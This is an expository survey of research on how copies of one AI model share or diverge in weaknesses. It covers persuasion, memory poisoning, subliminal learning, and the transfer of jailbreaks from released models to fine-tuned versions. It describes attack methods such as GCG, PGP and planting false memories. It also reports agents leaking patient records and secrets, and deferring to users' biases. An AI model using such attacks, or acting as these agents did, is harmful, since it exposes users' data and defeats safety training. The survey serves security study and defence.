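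Studies of personas seem to conflict because they measure different things. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variation in how agents described themselves, and the choice of model for 0.3%. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) found that in groups that mixed four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in behaviour and the persona 5.6%. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) found that the setting of a task explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as the persona did. Two copies in different jobs might therefore act quite differently at work but alike when given the same task.

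*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes two characters built on the same model. When asked how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, they wrote in clearly different voices but gave much the same advice.

Some personas reduce a weakness. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), telling models to act as a safety monitor raised their refusals of harmful requests by up to 17.7 percentage points on one test. An operator could give every copy that instruction.

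### Yielding to persuasion

A copy that has read many arguments may answer differently from one that has read none. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had another model try to change their minds over ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position on 61% to 73% of the questions, depending on the persuasion technique, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 15% to 29%. Even without a debate, Grok 4 changed its answers on 27% of political questions after reading long texts from the opposing side.

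The models' stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, while their behavior, such as which tool they chose, changed more as the conversation went on. By that measure, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally changeable, at roughly 40%.

Conversations thus make copies' opinions diverge, but how often each model changed its opinion varied little with the persuasion technique. A copy's weights seem to largely determine how easily it can be persuaded, while its history determines which opinions it has been persuaded to adopt. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to persuade.

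In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten agents debated answers over three rounds. Agents in teams that mixed two models adopted their peers' most common answer about as often as agents in single-model teams. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team was less accurate than a team made up only of its better model.

### Weaknesses that memory adds

Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked whether harmless memories alone make an agent less safe. They stopped each agent at intervals, froze its memory and gave it the same test messages, because a rise in failures over time could come from changes in the work. When they replayed one Enron employee's mailbox from the months before the company's collapse, for example, failures accumulated even for an agent without memory, since the emails grew more sensitive. In these tests, they counted a failure only if a copy with no memory handled the message safely and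 they could trace the fault to something the agent had retrieved.

Failures rose as memories accumulated. Memory systems that searched far back reached failure rates of about 30% to 50% in two simulated offices, while one that kept only recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates overstate everyday risk, because the researchers chose some test messages that had already caused a failure in a pilot run. In a typical case, the medical assistant retrieved one diabetic patient's records while answering another diabetic patient and put them in the reply. An assistant with the same weights at a different practice could leak its own patients' records in the same way, though not the first practice's.

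The pattern also appeared in agents that work on a developer's computer. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed passwords and similar secrets more often after the researchers filled their memory with routine notes, and no agent flagged the problem. In the simulated offices, a program that inspected retrieved memories before the model replied caught at least 97% of memory failures. Its overall scores suggest around half its alarms were false.

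Memory can also make an agent more likely to agree with its user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases where a stored fact about the user could lead the model to confirm the user's biases. The median failure rate was 97%. In a control with five models, the rate was about 30% with memory disabled. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models agreed with users' misconceptions more often with memory systems than with the plain chat history, and traced much of the increase to the step that turns conversations into stored entries. Two copies that had stored years of different managers' opinions might therefore each defer to their own manager.

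Copies with different memories can still change in the same way. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. Even a short memory of past rounds sharply reduced cooperation, whether or not the agents had assigned personalities. The model's reasoning about the past also grew more negative as the memory lengthened.

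False entries are a more serious risk. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gave agents a clean memory of a five-day working week and tested whether they would store false information and act on it. They stored it in 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%. The lowest rate for any combination of agent and model was 28%, in an agent that treats memories as past examples instead of facts.

A false memory harms only the copy that holds it, unless the operator has given all the copies a shared memory store. Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar pattern among human forecasters. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than others, but members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people from different teams.

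### Warnings kept in memory

An agent's memory can also contain a warning about a known trick, and *The Envelope Layer* (2026) reports a preliminary test of whether such memories change how often attacks succeed. An attack succeeded less often against an agent whose memory recorded that the attack had failed than against an agent with no record of it. It succeeded more often when the memory recorded a success. With both records, the success rate was close to the no-record level in three of four test groups and clearly above it in the fourth.

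An agent that doesn't notice it has been deceived may record the episode as ordinary business, which could make the next deception easier. Even if every copy has a written warning, the software must retrieve it at the right moment. A warning filed under invoices may not come up when the same trick arrives as a refund request. The experiment tested the attack described in the memory but no variations on it.

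Ordinary experience may protect an agent too. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini accepted every false entry when its memory was empty, but only 25% of them when its memory held correct and relevant records. A copy that started each day afresh, like one of Hanson's spurs, would lack this protection, but it would also avoid the clutter that made Al-Tawaha and colleagues' agents careless.

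### Agents that have run for months

None of these experiments followed working agents for months. Alisch and colleagues' worlds ran for about three days each. Al-Tawaha and colleagues replayed up to 4,000 interactions, including mail received over twenty months, but the agents processed the mail in one run, with no changes of model or software.

The experiments also leave out the comparison that matters most for shared weakness, which is to give the same attacks to copies of one agent that have spent months in different jobs and count how often they fail on the same ones. Comparing these copies with copies that have empty memories would show how much the separate work had changed, and comparing them with agents on other models would show how much of the overlap came from the attacks themselves. Beaumaster and Schrater's method could be used to count the shared failures, but the copies they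 tested had no separate past.

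## Neural networks copied and then trained apart

Agents that differ only in their notes still run on identical weights. Engineers can also copy a network and keep training each copy separately, so that their weights become different. This is the nearest laboratory equivalent to copying a mind and giving the copies different lives. Researchers have done it many times, mostly to learn how training works, and their results show how much the copies still share after separate training.

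### Copying a network partway through training

Training shows a network its examples in small batches, in random order, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much this randomness alone could make two copies of a network differ. They trained image classifiers for a set number of steps, copied them, and finished training both copies on the same images, but in different orders and with different random alterations.

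Frankle and colleagues compared the finished copies by blending their weights in 30 proportions, from all of one copy to all of the other. In an even blend, each weight is halfway between its values in the two copies. Every blend works about as well as the copies do if they have reached essentially the same solution, but the blends in the middle do worse if the solutions are different. Each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point in a landscape whose height is the network's error. Training moves downhill, and the blends lie on a straight line between the two finished copies, which either stays on the floor of one valley or crosses a ridge.

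When Frankle and colleagues split the copies before any training, blends midway between the copies did no better than guessing for every network except the smallest. Later splits produced smaller rises in error between the copies, until the rise fell below two percentage points, which the researchers counted as no rise.

| Network | Task | Share of training after which copies stay in one valley |
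|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None (stable from the start) |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 20% |

Copies that split late also have less training left to diverge, which might have explained the pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this explanation on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every pair a full training run after the split, and the ridges were the same as before.

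Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues repeated the experiment with a similar small network in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). The ridge vanished if the split came after the first two or three of 200 passes through the data. They also measured how often two copies gave different labels to the same test image, divided by how often they would differ if their errors were unrelated. This ratio is 0 for identical copies and 1 for copies with unrelated errors. When a test has only two possible answers and the copies are equally accurate, the ratio equals one minus the correlation between their errors.

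Copies in the same valley disagreed less than copies in different valleys, and the later they had split, the less they disagreed. They still disagreed noticeably, so sharing a valley made their errors more alike but not identical.

The copies in these experiments learned from the same images, so their separate experience was more like reading the same books in a different order than leading different lives. Frankle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which copies learned from separate sets of handwritten digits and still ended up in the same valley, but that was the easiest of the tasks, and copies rarely separate on it anyway.

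Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing the weights of one. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different valleys of the loss landscape, but the same change made later did not have this effect. Two networks can therefore reach different solutions even when their training data are identical. Some of what geneticists call non-shared environment in twins may be chance of this kind, acting while the brain is still forming.

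### What averaging can miss

Two copies can behave identically even if there is a ridge of high error between them. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, provided their connections move with them. For example, if the first neuron responds to edges and the second to colour in one network, and the roles are reversed in another, the two networks could behave identically. Yet averaging them would produce two neurons that each respond to a mix of both. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight-line averaging typically works only if the networks shared their early training or if someone first rearranges the neurons to match. Comparing the copies' answers, as Fort and colleagues' measure of disagreement does, therefore gives better evidence about shared weaknesses than comparing their weights.

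The averaging results still suggest that copied adults would stay close to one another, as fine-tuned language models do, since both split from the original long after the early period in which networks are easily diverted. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that models made from one pretrained model remain in its valley, whereas networks trained independently end up in disconnected ones. Engineers use this to combine models, as in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which successfully blends the weights of a model trained to follow instructions with those of one trained to reason at length.

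Larger models seem to tolerate more change. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of several models. In models with seven or eight billion weights, test scores stayed almost constant up to a certain size of change and then collapsed. In a model with half a billion weights, scores declined gradually. They also moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B towards those of a version its developer had trained further on similar data, and its safety score held up as well as it did under random changes. Training on less similar data lowered the scores sooner. If mild further training preserves a model's abilities, it probably preserves many of its weaknesses too, although Chen and colleagues measured only the abilities.

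Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Copies made late in training may therefore still diverge.

### One hundred copies of one language model

The best-known counterexample is a study of BERT, a small language model from 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, and differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting values of the small output layer that gives the verdict.

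The copies were almost interchangeable on ordinary test questions, with scores between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. Since each copy was wrong on about 16% of them, that level of agreement implies a correlation of at least 0.74 between two copies' errors, about the same as for copies of Claude Opus 5.5 playing Hanabi. All 100 copies got the same 526 questions wrong, about a third of each copy's mistakes. A few of those questions arguably had the wrong answer marked as correct, so not all of the overlap is a shared weakness.

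The researchers then gave the copies sentences designed to expose a shortcut. A model can do well on the ordinary test by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The new test included pairs for which this is false:

| Type of sentence | Example of a false inference | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The judge thanked the pilot", so the pilot thanked the judge | 0% | 19% | 66% |
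| Added phrase | "The pilot beside the judge thanked the baker", so the baker thanked the judge | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | "The pilot thanked the baker who the judge hired", so the baker thanked the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Joined nouns | "The pilot thanked the judge and the baker", so the judge thanked the baker | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | "The pilot was thanked by the judge", so the pilot thanked the judge | 0% | 1% | 4% |

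Although their separate training had differed only by chance, one copy wrongly accepted every swapped sentence, while another correctly rejected two-thirds of them. Guessing would score 50%. The copies' ordinary scores would have given an employer little basis for choosing between them.

Separate training changed how strongly each copy relied on the shortcut, but every copy still relied on it, so the spread in their scores doesn't mean they were independent. The average copy failed on 81% of the swapped sentences, so when one copy got such a sentence wrong, another would too about four times in five. Even the best copy failed on a third of them. No copy got more than 4% of the passive sentences right.

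McCoy and colleagues suspect that the training data left several solutions equally attractive, and that small chance differences determined which one each copy reached. They suggest training on a wider range of sentence types, which would leave fewer solutions that ignore grammar. For copied workers, this means that chance is most likely to cause divergence in situations that neither the original's past nor the copies' training has covered. The copies agree where training settles the right answer, as it did for most of the ordinary questions.

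### Two groups with different shortcuts

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applied the averaging test to McCoy and colleagues' copies. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that copies of a pretrained network all stay in one valley, but these copies fell into two. Blends of two copies from the same group worked, while blends across the groups performed worse. The larger group took account of sentence structure, and the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of the same copies, describes dividing them by valley as essentially equivalent to dividing them by performance on the word-overlap sentences.

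The copies that resisted the word-overlap shortcut tended to use a different one, treating a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it. Such a copy might label "Unless the pilot resigned, the judge left" as implying that the pilot resigned. The copies that did well on these sentences were mostly in the group that used word overlap. An attacker would therefore need about two tricks to fool most of the hundred copies, far fewer than if each copy had its own weakness. Copies near the boundary between the groups behaved a little like those on the other side.

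Further training mostly deepened the division. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to recognise questions that mean the same thing, and again found groups of copies that used different shortcuts. As training continued, some copies near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly separated from the other. The copies that relied most on a shortcut kept relying on it.

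The evidence on whether fine-tuned copies of larger models are more alike is mixed. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a preliminary experiment that suggests the opposite. Two sizes of BERT were each fine-tuned 1,000 times on a paraphrase task, and the larger model's error rates varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points against 0.80. Correcting for chance in which questions were in the test widened the gap to 2.08 against 0.21. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and a spread in overall error rates doesn't show whether the copies had different weaknesses or the same weakness to different degrees.

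### Traits that pass from one copy to another

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a copy can also acquire a new trait from another copy after the split, an effect they named subliminal learning. A model with a particular trait produces data unrelated to that trait, and a second model picks up the trait by training on the data.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, actor or politician, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removed anything that was not a correctly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the lists without ever showing it the instruction. A control student trained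 on lists from a copy with no special instruction.

In one of the largest effects, the teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump, and the student built on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, so someone inspecting the data would probably find nothing wrong.

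Other results were weaker. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers, the model Gemma responded less than Qwen, and Ministral barely responded. Susceptibility to this influence therefore depends on the model, and all copies of one model would presumably inherit it.

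### Why a common start matters

Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally did not pass between models that had started from different weights, and they gave a mathematical reason. The argument concerns a single, very small training step. Let θ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and suppose that further training has moved the teacher to θ + v, where v is the small change that produces the trait. For any given input, let J be the table of numbers recording how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jv. Training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

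Δ = η Jᵀ(Jv)

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the student's change by the teacher's shows whether they point the same way:

v · Δ = η |Jv|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input. In principle, a list of numbers works as well as a sentence about owls. If the student had started from other weights, it would have a different table, J′, and the product would be η times J′v times the gap between the two outputs. That could be positive or negative, so the student would have no particular tendency to move towards the teacher.

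The argument shows the direction of one training step but not how far thousands of steps will move the student. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) found that the first step points in a distorted version of the teacher's direction. Further training corrects the distortion but also magnifies the errors that arise because the student sees only the words the teacher happened to choose. A student that saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible word recovered the direction from hundreds of examples, while one that saw only the chosen words needed far more.

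The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but many of the experiments use a teacher with the original weights and an added instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They recorded a model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text, with and without the instruction, and averaged the difference to get a single direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it generated its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Students trained on the unaltered numbers developed a closely matching direction, and cancelling it removed more than half of the trait's effect on their answers.

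A direction of this kind means something only inside models that represent ideas in the same way. Blank and colleagues took directions for ten traits from Qwen and from another model, OLMo, and tested whether each model's direction helped it predict numbers that the other had produced. The directions reliably helped only with numbers from the same model. But when they compared two OLMo models that share an origin, the directions helped in every combination, even though one model had later been trained to follow instructions and the other to reason.

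### How much the models must share

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model with versions that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining text, or both. They counted a run as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

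| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
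| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues stress that a common start is not strictly necessary, since some transfer occurred in every row. Even when both starting weights and text order differed, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would seldom have produced more than 586. For copies, the drop after the first row matters more. The second row's models are copies that split before any training and then read the same text in a different order, and their median gain was five-sixths lower. Frankle and colleagues' image networks also separated when copied at that point. Transfer between OLMo models that shared starting weights but not pretraining text was no more common than between models that shared neither.

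Traits pass most easily, then, between models that share the same pretraining, much as copies of an adult mind would share the same life before copying. Tang and colleagues warn that their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students' general language ability had worsened.

A student can acquire a trait from a different model more readily when it learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities, as engineers sometimes arrange. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 the different model passed on more of it than a copy of the student did. But the lists include the teacher's probabilities for the names of animals, so the preference is partly visible in them. When Tang and colleagues removed those names, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M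 to the larger Pythia-410M, although some still passed between copies of Pythia-160M.

### Disputes about how robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA needs less computing power than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In their Qwen experiments, the transfer was strongest with an add-on of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA. Tang and colleagues, however, obtained it while training all the weights of Pythia-160M. Differences in the models or training settings may explain the disagreement, and Pythia-160M is far smaller than the models that companies deploy.

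The trait may also appear only under instructions like those used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with Qwen's default instructions in place. When asked for its favourite animal under the same instructions, the student named the wolf 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. With no instructions, the figure was 12.9%. A copy that had picked up a trait in this way might therefore show it in one job and seem normal in another, so tests under a single set of instructions could miss it.

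Data that fails to change a student may still be harmful. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) worked backwards from the data to the teacher's instruction, and recovered it approximately even when the data had hardly affected the students, as with two Llama-3 models. The trait was present in the data, and a student with a different origin or training method might have absorbed it.

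If the effect holds up in larger models, a firm could spread a fault among its copies after they had separated. Suppose one copied clerk develops a habit of approving anything from a certain supplier, and the firm trains the other copies on that clerk's routine paperwork, with every mention of the supplier removed. The other copies might still acquire the habit, and a worker copied from someone else would be less likely to. This has no equivalent in twins, who don't pick up each other's tastes by reading each other's shopping lists.

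The replications mostly tested favourite animals and similar preferences, which are not weaknesses in themselves. One side effect was closer to a weakness. Qwen normally declined to name a favourite politician 20% to 25% of the time, but students that had absorbed a preference from the number lists declined less often, even though the lists contained nothing about politics or refusing.

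## Jailbreaks that carry over from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions

Many companies fine-tune a language model whose weights are public and let customers use their version only over the internet. An attacker can download the original model, search for jailbreaks in private and then try them on the company's version. Someone who stole an emulation could likewise search in private for ways to manipulate it, then try them on other copies.

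Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how often jailbreaks carry over from a released model to its fine-tuned versions. They fine-tuned each of several released chat models on five harmless datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming exercises and one of school mathematics. They then searched for jailbreaks on each released model and tried them on its five versions and on versions of the other models. Across seven released models, jailbreaks worked best on versions of the model they came from and much less well on versions of other models.

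Tan and colleagues call the released models "pretrained", but the developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions therefore share both that safety training and the training before it, so a jailbreak that carries over might exploit a flaw from either stage.

### How many jailbreaks carry over

The transfer success rate is the share of inputs that jailbreak both the released model and the fine-tuned version. A third model classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. To check its classifications, two people read 50 answers it had counted as successes. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and vaguer harmful content in the other 13.

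The transfer success rate counts every input tried, including those that never worked on the released model, so it is not a concordance. If 47 inputs out of 100 defeat the released model and 25 defeat both, the transfer success rate is 25%, but an input that worked on the released model has a 25/47, or 53%, chance of working on the fine-tuned version too. The table shows this conversion for eight models, using a revised edition of the paper's results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The first three columns of figures are for GCG, a widely used automatic attack, and the last is for PGP, an attack that Tan and colleagues designed to find inputs that carry over.

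| Released model | GCG inputs that defeat it | GCG inputs that defeat it and a fine-tuned version | Share of successful GCG inputs that carry over | Share of successful PGP inputs that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47% | 25.0% | 53% | 85% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28% | 11.6% | 41% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 24.2% | 36% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 63% | 25.2% | 40% | 88% |
| Qwen-7B | 56% | 17.0% | 30% | 76% |
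| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 31.0% | 49% | 85% |
| Gemma-7B | 41% | 16.2% | 40% | 55% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70% | 40.8% | 58% | 78% |

On average, 43% of successful GCG inputs carried over to the fine-tuned versions, compared with 78% for PGP. The GCG figure better indicates how much a released model and its fine-tuned version have in common, while the PGP figure is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

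Inputs that failed on the released model hardly ever worked on a fine-tuned version. In the first edition of the paper, which used a different set of requests, an average of 25.6% of GCG inputs made on Llama-2-7B worked on a version, and 24.4% worked on both models. An input that failed on Llama-2-7B therefore had about a 2% chance of working on a version, partly because the attack had fitted its inputs to the released model. The chance was even lower for the other three models tested. Subtracting each model's chance from the share of its successful inputs that also worked on a version leaves a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 between a released model and its versions.

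When an attacker could inspect a fine-tuned version's weights and run GCG directly on it, the success rate on HarmBench was within two percentage points of the original model's in all eight cases. Fine-tuning thus changed which inputs worked without making the models harder to jailbreak. In the liability model, this means the copies diverged while p stayed about the same.

### How much comes from a common origin

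Unrelated models can share weaknesses. Most chat models learn from similar text and receive similar safety training, so one jailbreak might work on many of them.

In the first edition, PGP inputs made on Llama-2-7B had a transfer success rate of 54% to 69% on its five fine-tuned versions. Inputs made the same way on five other models never exceeded 4%. One of those other models was Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same company with the same type of safety training. On this evidence, nearly all the shared weakness came from the common weights, and similar training contributed very little.

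The revised edition, however, changed PGP's search so that its inputs read like natural language, and many of the unrelated source models then gave transfer success rates above 60%. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of input exploit different flaws. A string of odd characters fitted to one set of weights should work only on closely related models, whereas persuasive text can exploit something that most chat models learned.

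In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied the second kind more broadly. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 inputs on 20 models from three families. They measured how similarly two models represent text by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together internally. When two models were very similar, an input's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so close similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for sharing. All 20 models were official releases, so the study didn't compare copies fine-tuned for different jobs.

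Unrelated models can also become more alike. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and included the imitator's own refusals in the training so that it would keep refusing. In the most successful of three pairings, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator transferred better to the imitated model after this training, although the imitator had never seen that model respond to a harmful request. Subliminal learning passes traits mostly between models with a common origin, but these models came from different families. Two workers copied from different people might come to share weaknesses if one learned the job by imitating the other.

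Some weaknesses belong to a single lineage, and engineers use them to identify a model's ancestor. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses inputs that exploit five base models' tendency to obey instructions hidden in text. These inputs identified most of the base models' descendants among about 700 modified versions and almost never misidentified an unrelated model as a descendant. *RAFP* (2025) uses unusual prompts that draw the same response from every model in a lineage. Both methods select distinctive inputs, so they show that such weaknesses survive further training but not how common they are. Such methods also limit the protection gained by hiding which model a product came from. Tan and colleagues cite methods that identify the source with over 90% accuracy just by sending the product questions.

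The copies in a workforce therefore share two liabilities. One is common to nearly every mind of that kind, just as most people dislike seeming rude, and the other is specific to the person who was copied. Employing copies of several different people would reduce only the second.

### What the released model's internal states reveal

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the released model alone is enough to predict which jailbreaks will carry over. They recorded its activations on 250 inputs and trained a simple classifier on those activations to identify the inputs that worked on a fine-tuned version. In the first edition, the classifier was right 84% to 92% of the time for versions of Llama-2-7B and 68% to 72% for versions of Llama-3-8B.

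These figures are less impressive than they look, because the inputs that did not carry over include all those that had already failed on the released model. Of the 250 inputs made on Llama-2-7B, 88 worked on that model and 75 worked on the version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. If those 75 were all among the 88, predicting that only the inputs that worked on the original would work on the fine-tuned version, and that all of them would, would have been right for 237 of the 250, or 95%. The classifier was right for 86%. It may have learned mostly to recognise working jailbreaks, which is easier than predicting which of them will still work after fine-tuning.

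Two later results are better evidence. In the revised edition, classifiers trained on the results for some fine-tuned versions predicted what would happen on versions they had not seen, with greater accuracy when they used the model's deeper layers. PGP also uses the classifier to guide its search, and when Tan and colleagues raised the weight of this guidance from 0.2 to 0.8, the transfer success rate on one version rose from 56% to 66%. Two classifiers more complex than this one predicted slightly better, but inputs chosen with their help carried over only 2% to 3% of the time.

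If the released model's activations predict which jailbreaks will work on fine-tuned versions that nobody has trained yet, much of the vulnerability must lie in how the original model represents text. The fine-tuned versions inherit that representation, and their separate training leaves much of it in place.

### Different jobs and different training

The task a model was fine-tuned for affected PGP's success rate less than the pretrained model it came from. In the revised edition, Tan and colleagues tested PGP on five fine-tuned versions of each of 13 released models, which had between one billion and 70 billion weights. Success rates for versions of the same model differed by at most 14 percentage points, while the averages for different models ranged from 55% for Llama-3-70B to 89% for DeepSeek-7B. No single task consistently produced the safest version. PGP's success rate was 65% on a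 version of Llama-2-7B trained on difficult reasoning problems, close to the 66% to 78% for the other five versions.

PGP uses a few fine-tuned versions that the attacker can examine to learn which inputs carry over. These versions don't have to do the same job as the target. Against a Llama-2-7B version trained to program, the success rate was 72% when the attacker's versions included one trained on programming and 76% when they did not. Inputs made on one fine-tuned version also worked moderately well on the others. This comparison is the closest to two copies in different jobs, since neither model is the original.

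Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the training data made little difference. Training a LoRA add-on gave results comparable to full fine-tuning on the models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Tan and colleagues used only LoRA on the models with 70 billion weights, and they caution that full fine-tuning at that size might make jailbreaks carry over less often.

The separate experience in this study was brief. In the main experiments, each version made one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, which took about 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for the smaller models. Such versions stay close to the original, like other networks copied late in training. A copy that kept learning on the job for years might share fewer of the original's vulnerabilities to jailbreaks.

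### Defences

A company could try to remove the inherited weakness while fine-tuning, or add a safeguard when the product runs. Tan and colleagues tried several defences on versions of all eight models in the earlier table. The averages, again for PGP, are:

| Defence | Average transfer success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Rejecting inputs that do not read like natural text | 76% |
| Reminding the model to behave responsibly | 70% |
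| Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the training data | 65% |
| Retraining the model's internal response to harmful requests | 59% |
| Secretly transforming the released weights before fine-tuning | 26% |

In the last defence, which the researchers designed themselves, the company alters the public model's weights according to a secret key and then fine-tunes the result. The public model that an attacker practises on therefore differs from the one the company fine-tuned. An attacker who guessed ten keys at random and kept the best result had a success rate of 22% to 38%, depending on the model and task. Performance on ordinary work changed little. Accuracy on school mathematics was 28.3% without the defence and 29.3% with it, while the share of programs with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one coding task and from 100% to 96.1% on the other.

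The defence makes the public original less useful for developing jailbreaks, but it doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak for someone who has the protected weights. If a firm protected all its copies with one key, a jailbreak found on one would presumably still work on the rest. Giving each copy its own key might prevent that, and within minutes would make the copies differ in which jailbreaks work on them, a difference that separate jobs produce only partially.

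### Fine-tuned versions that resisted

The clearest case of resistance to these jailbreaks comes from models that take images as well as text. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), researchers altered images until they made a released model comply with harmful requests, then tested them on fine-tuned versions of that model. The images never worked when fine-tuning had changed the whole model or the part that processes images.

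A stronger attack, also prepared on the released model, succeeded 96.41% of the time on a fully fine-tuned model with two billion weights and 86.54% of the time on one with seven billion. Fine-tuning had therefore made the models immune to particular images without removing the underlying weakness. An employer who saw an old trick fail on a retrained copy could easily conclude, wrongly, that the weakness was gone.

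### Weaknesses that harmless training adds

Separate experience can also create weaknesses. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the same effect in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on mathematics problems, programming, or judging whether sentences are positive or negative. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that purely harmless examples could weaken the safety of instruction-tuned models.

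Tan and colleagues' models refused almost every harmful request made without a jailbreak, both before and after fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning was light, and differences in the starting models and settings may explain why other researchers saw larger drops in refusals.

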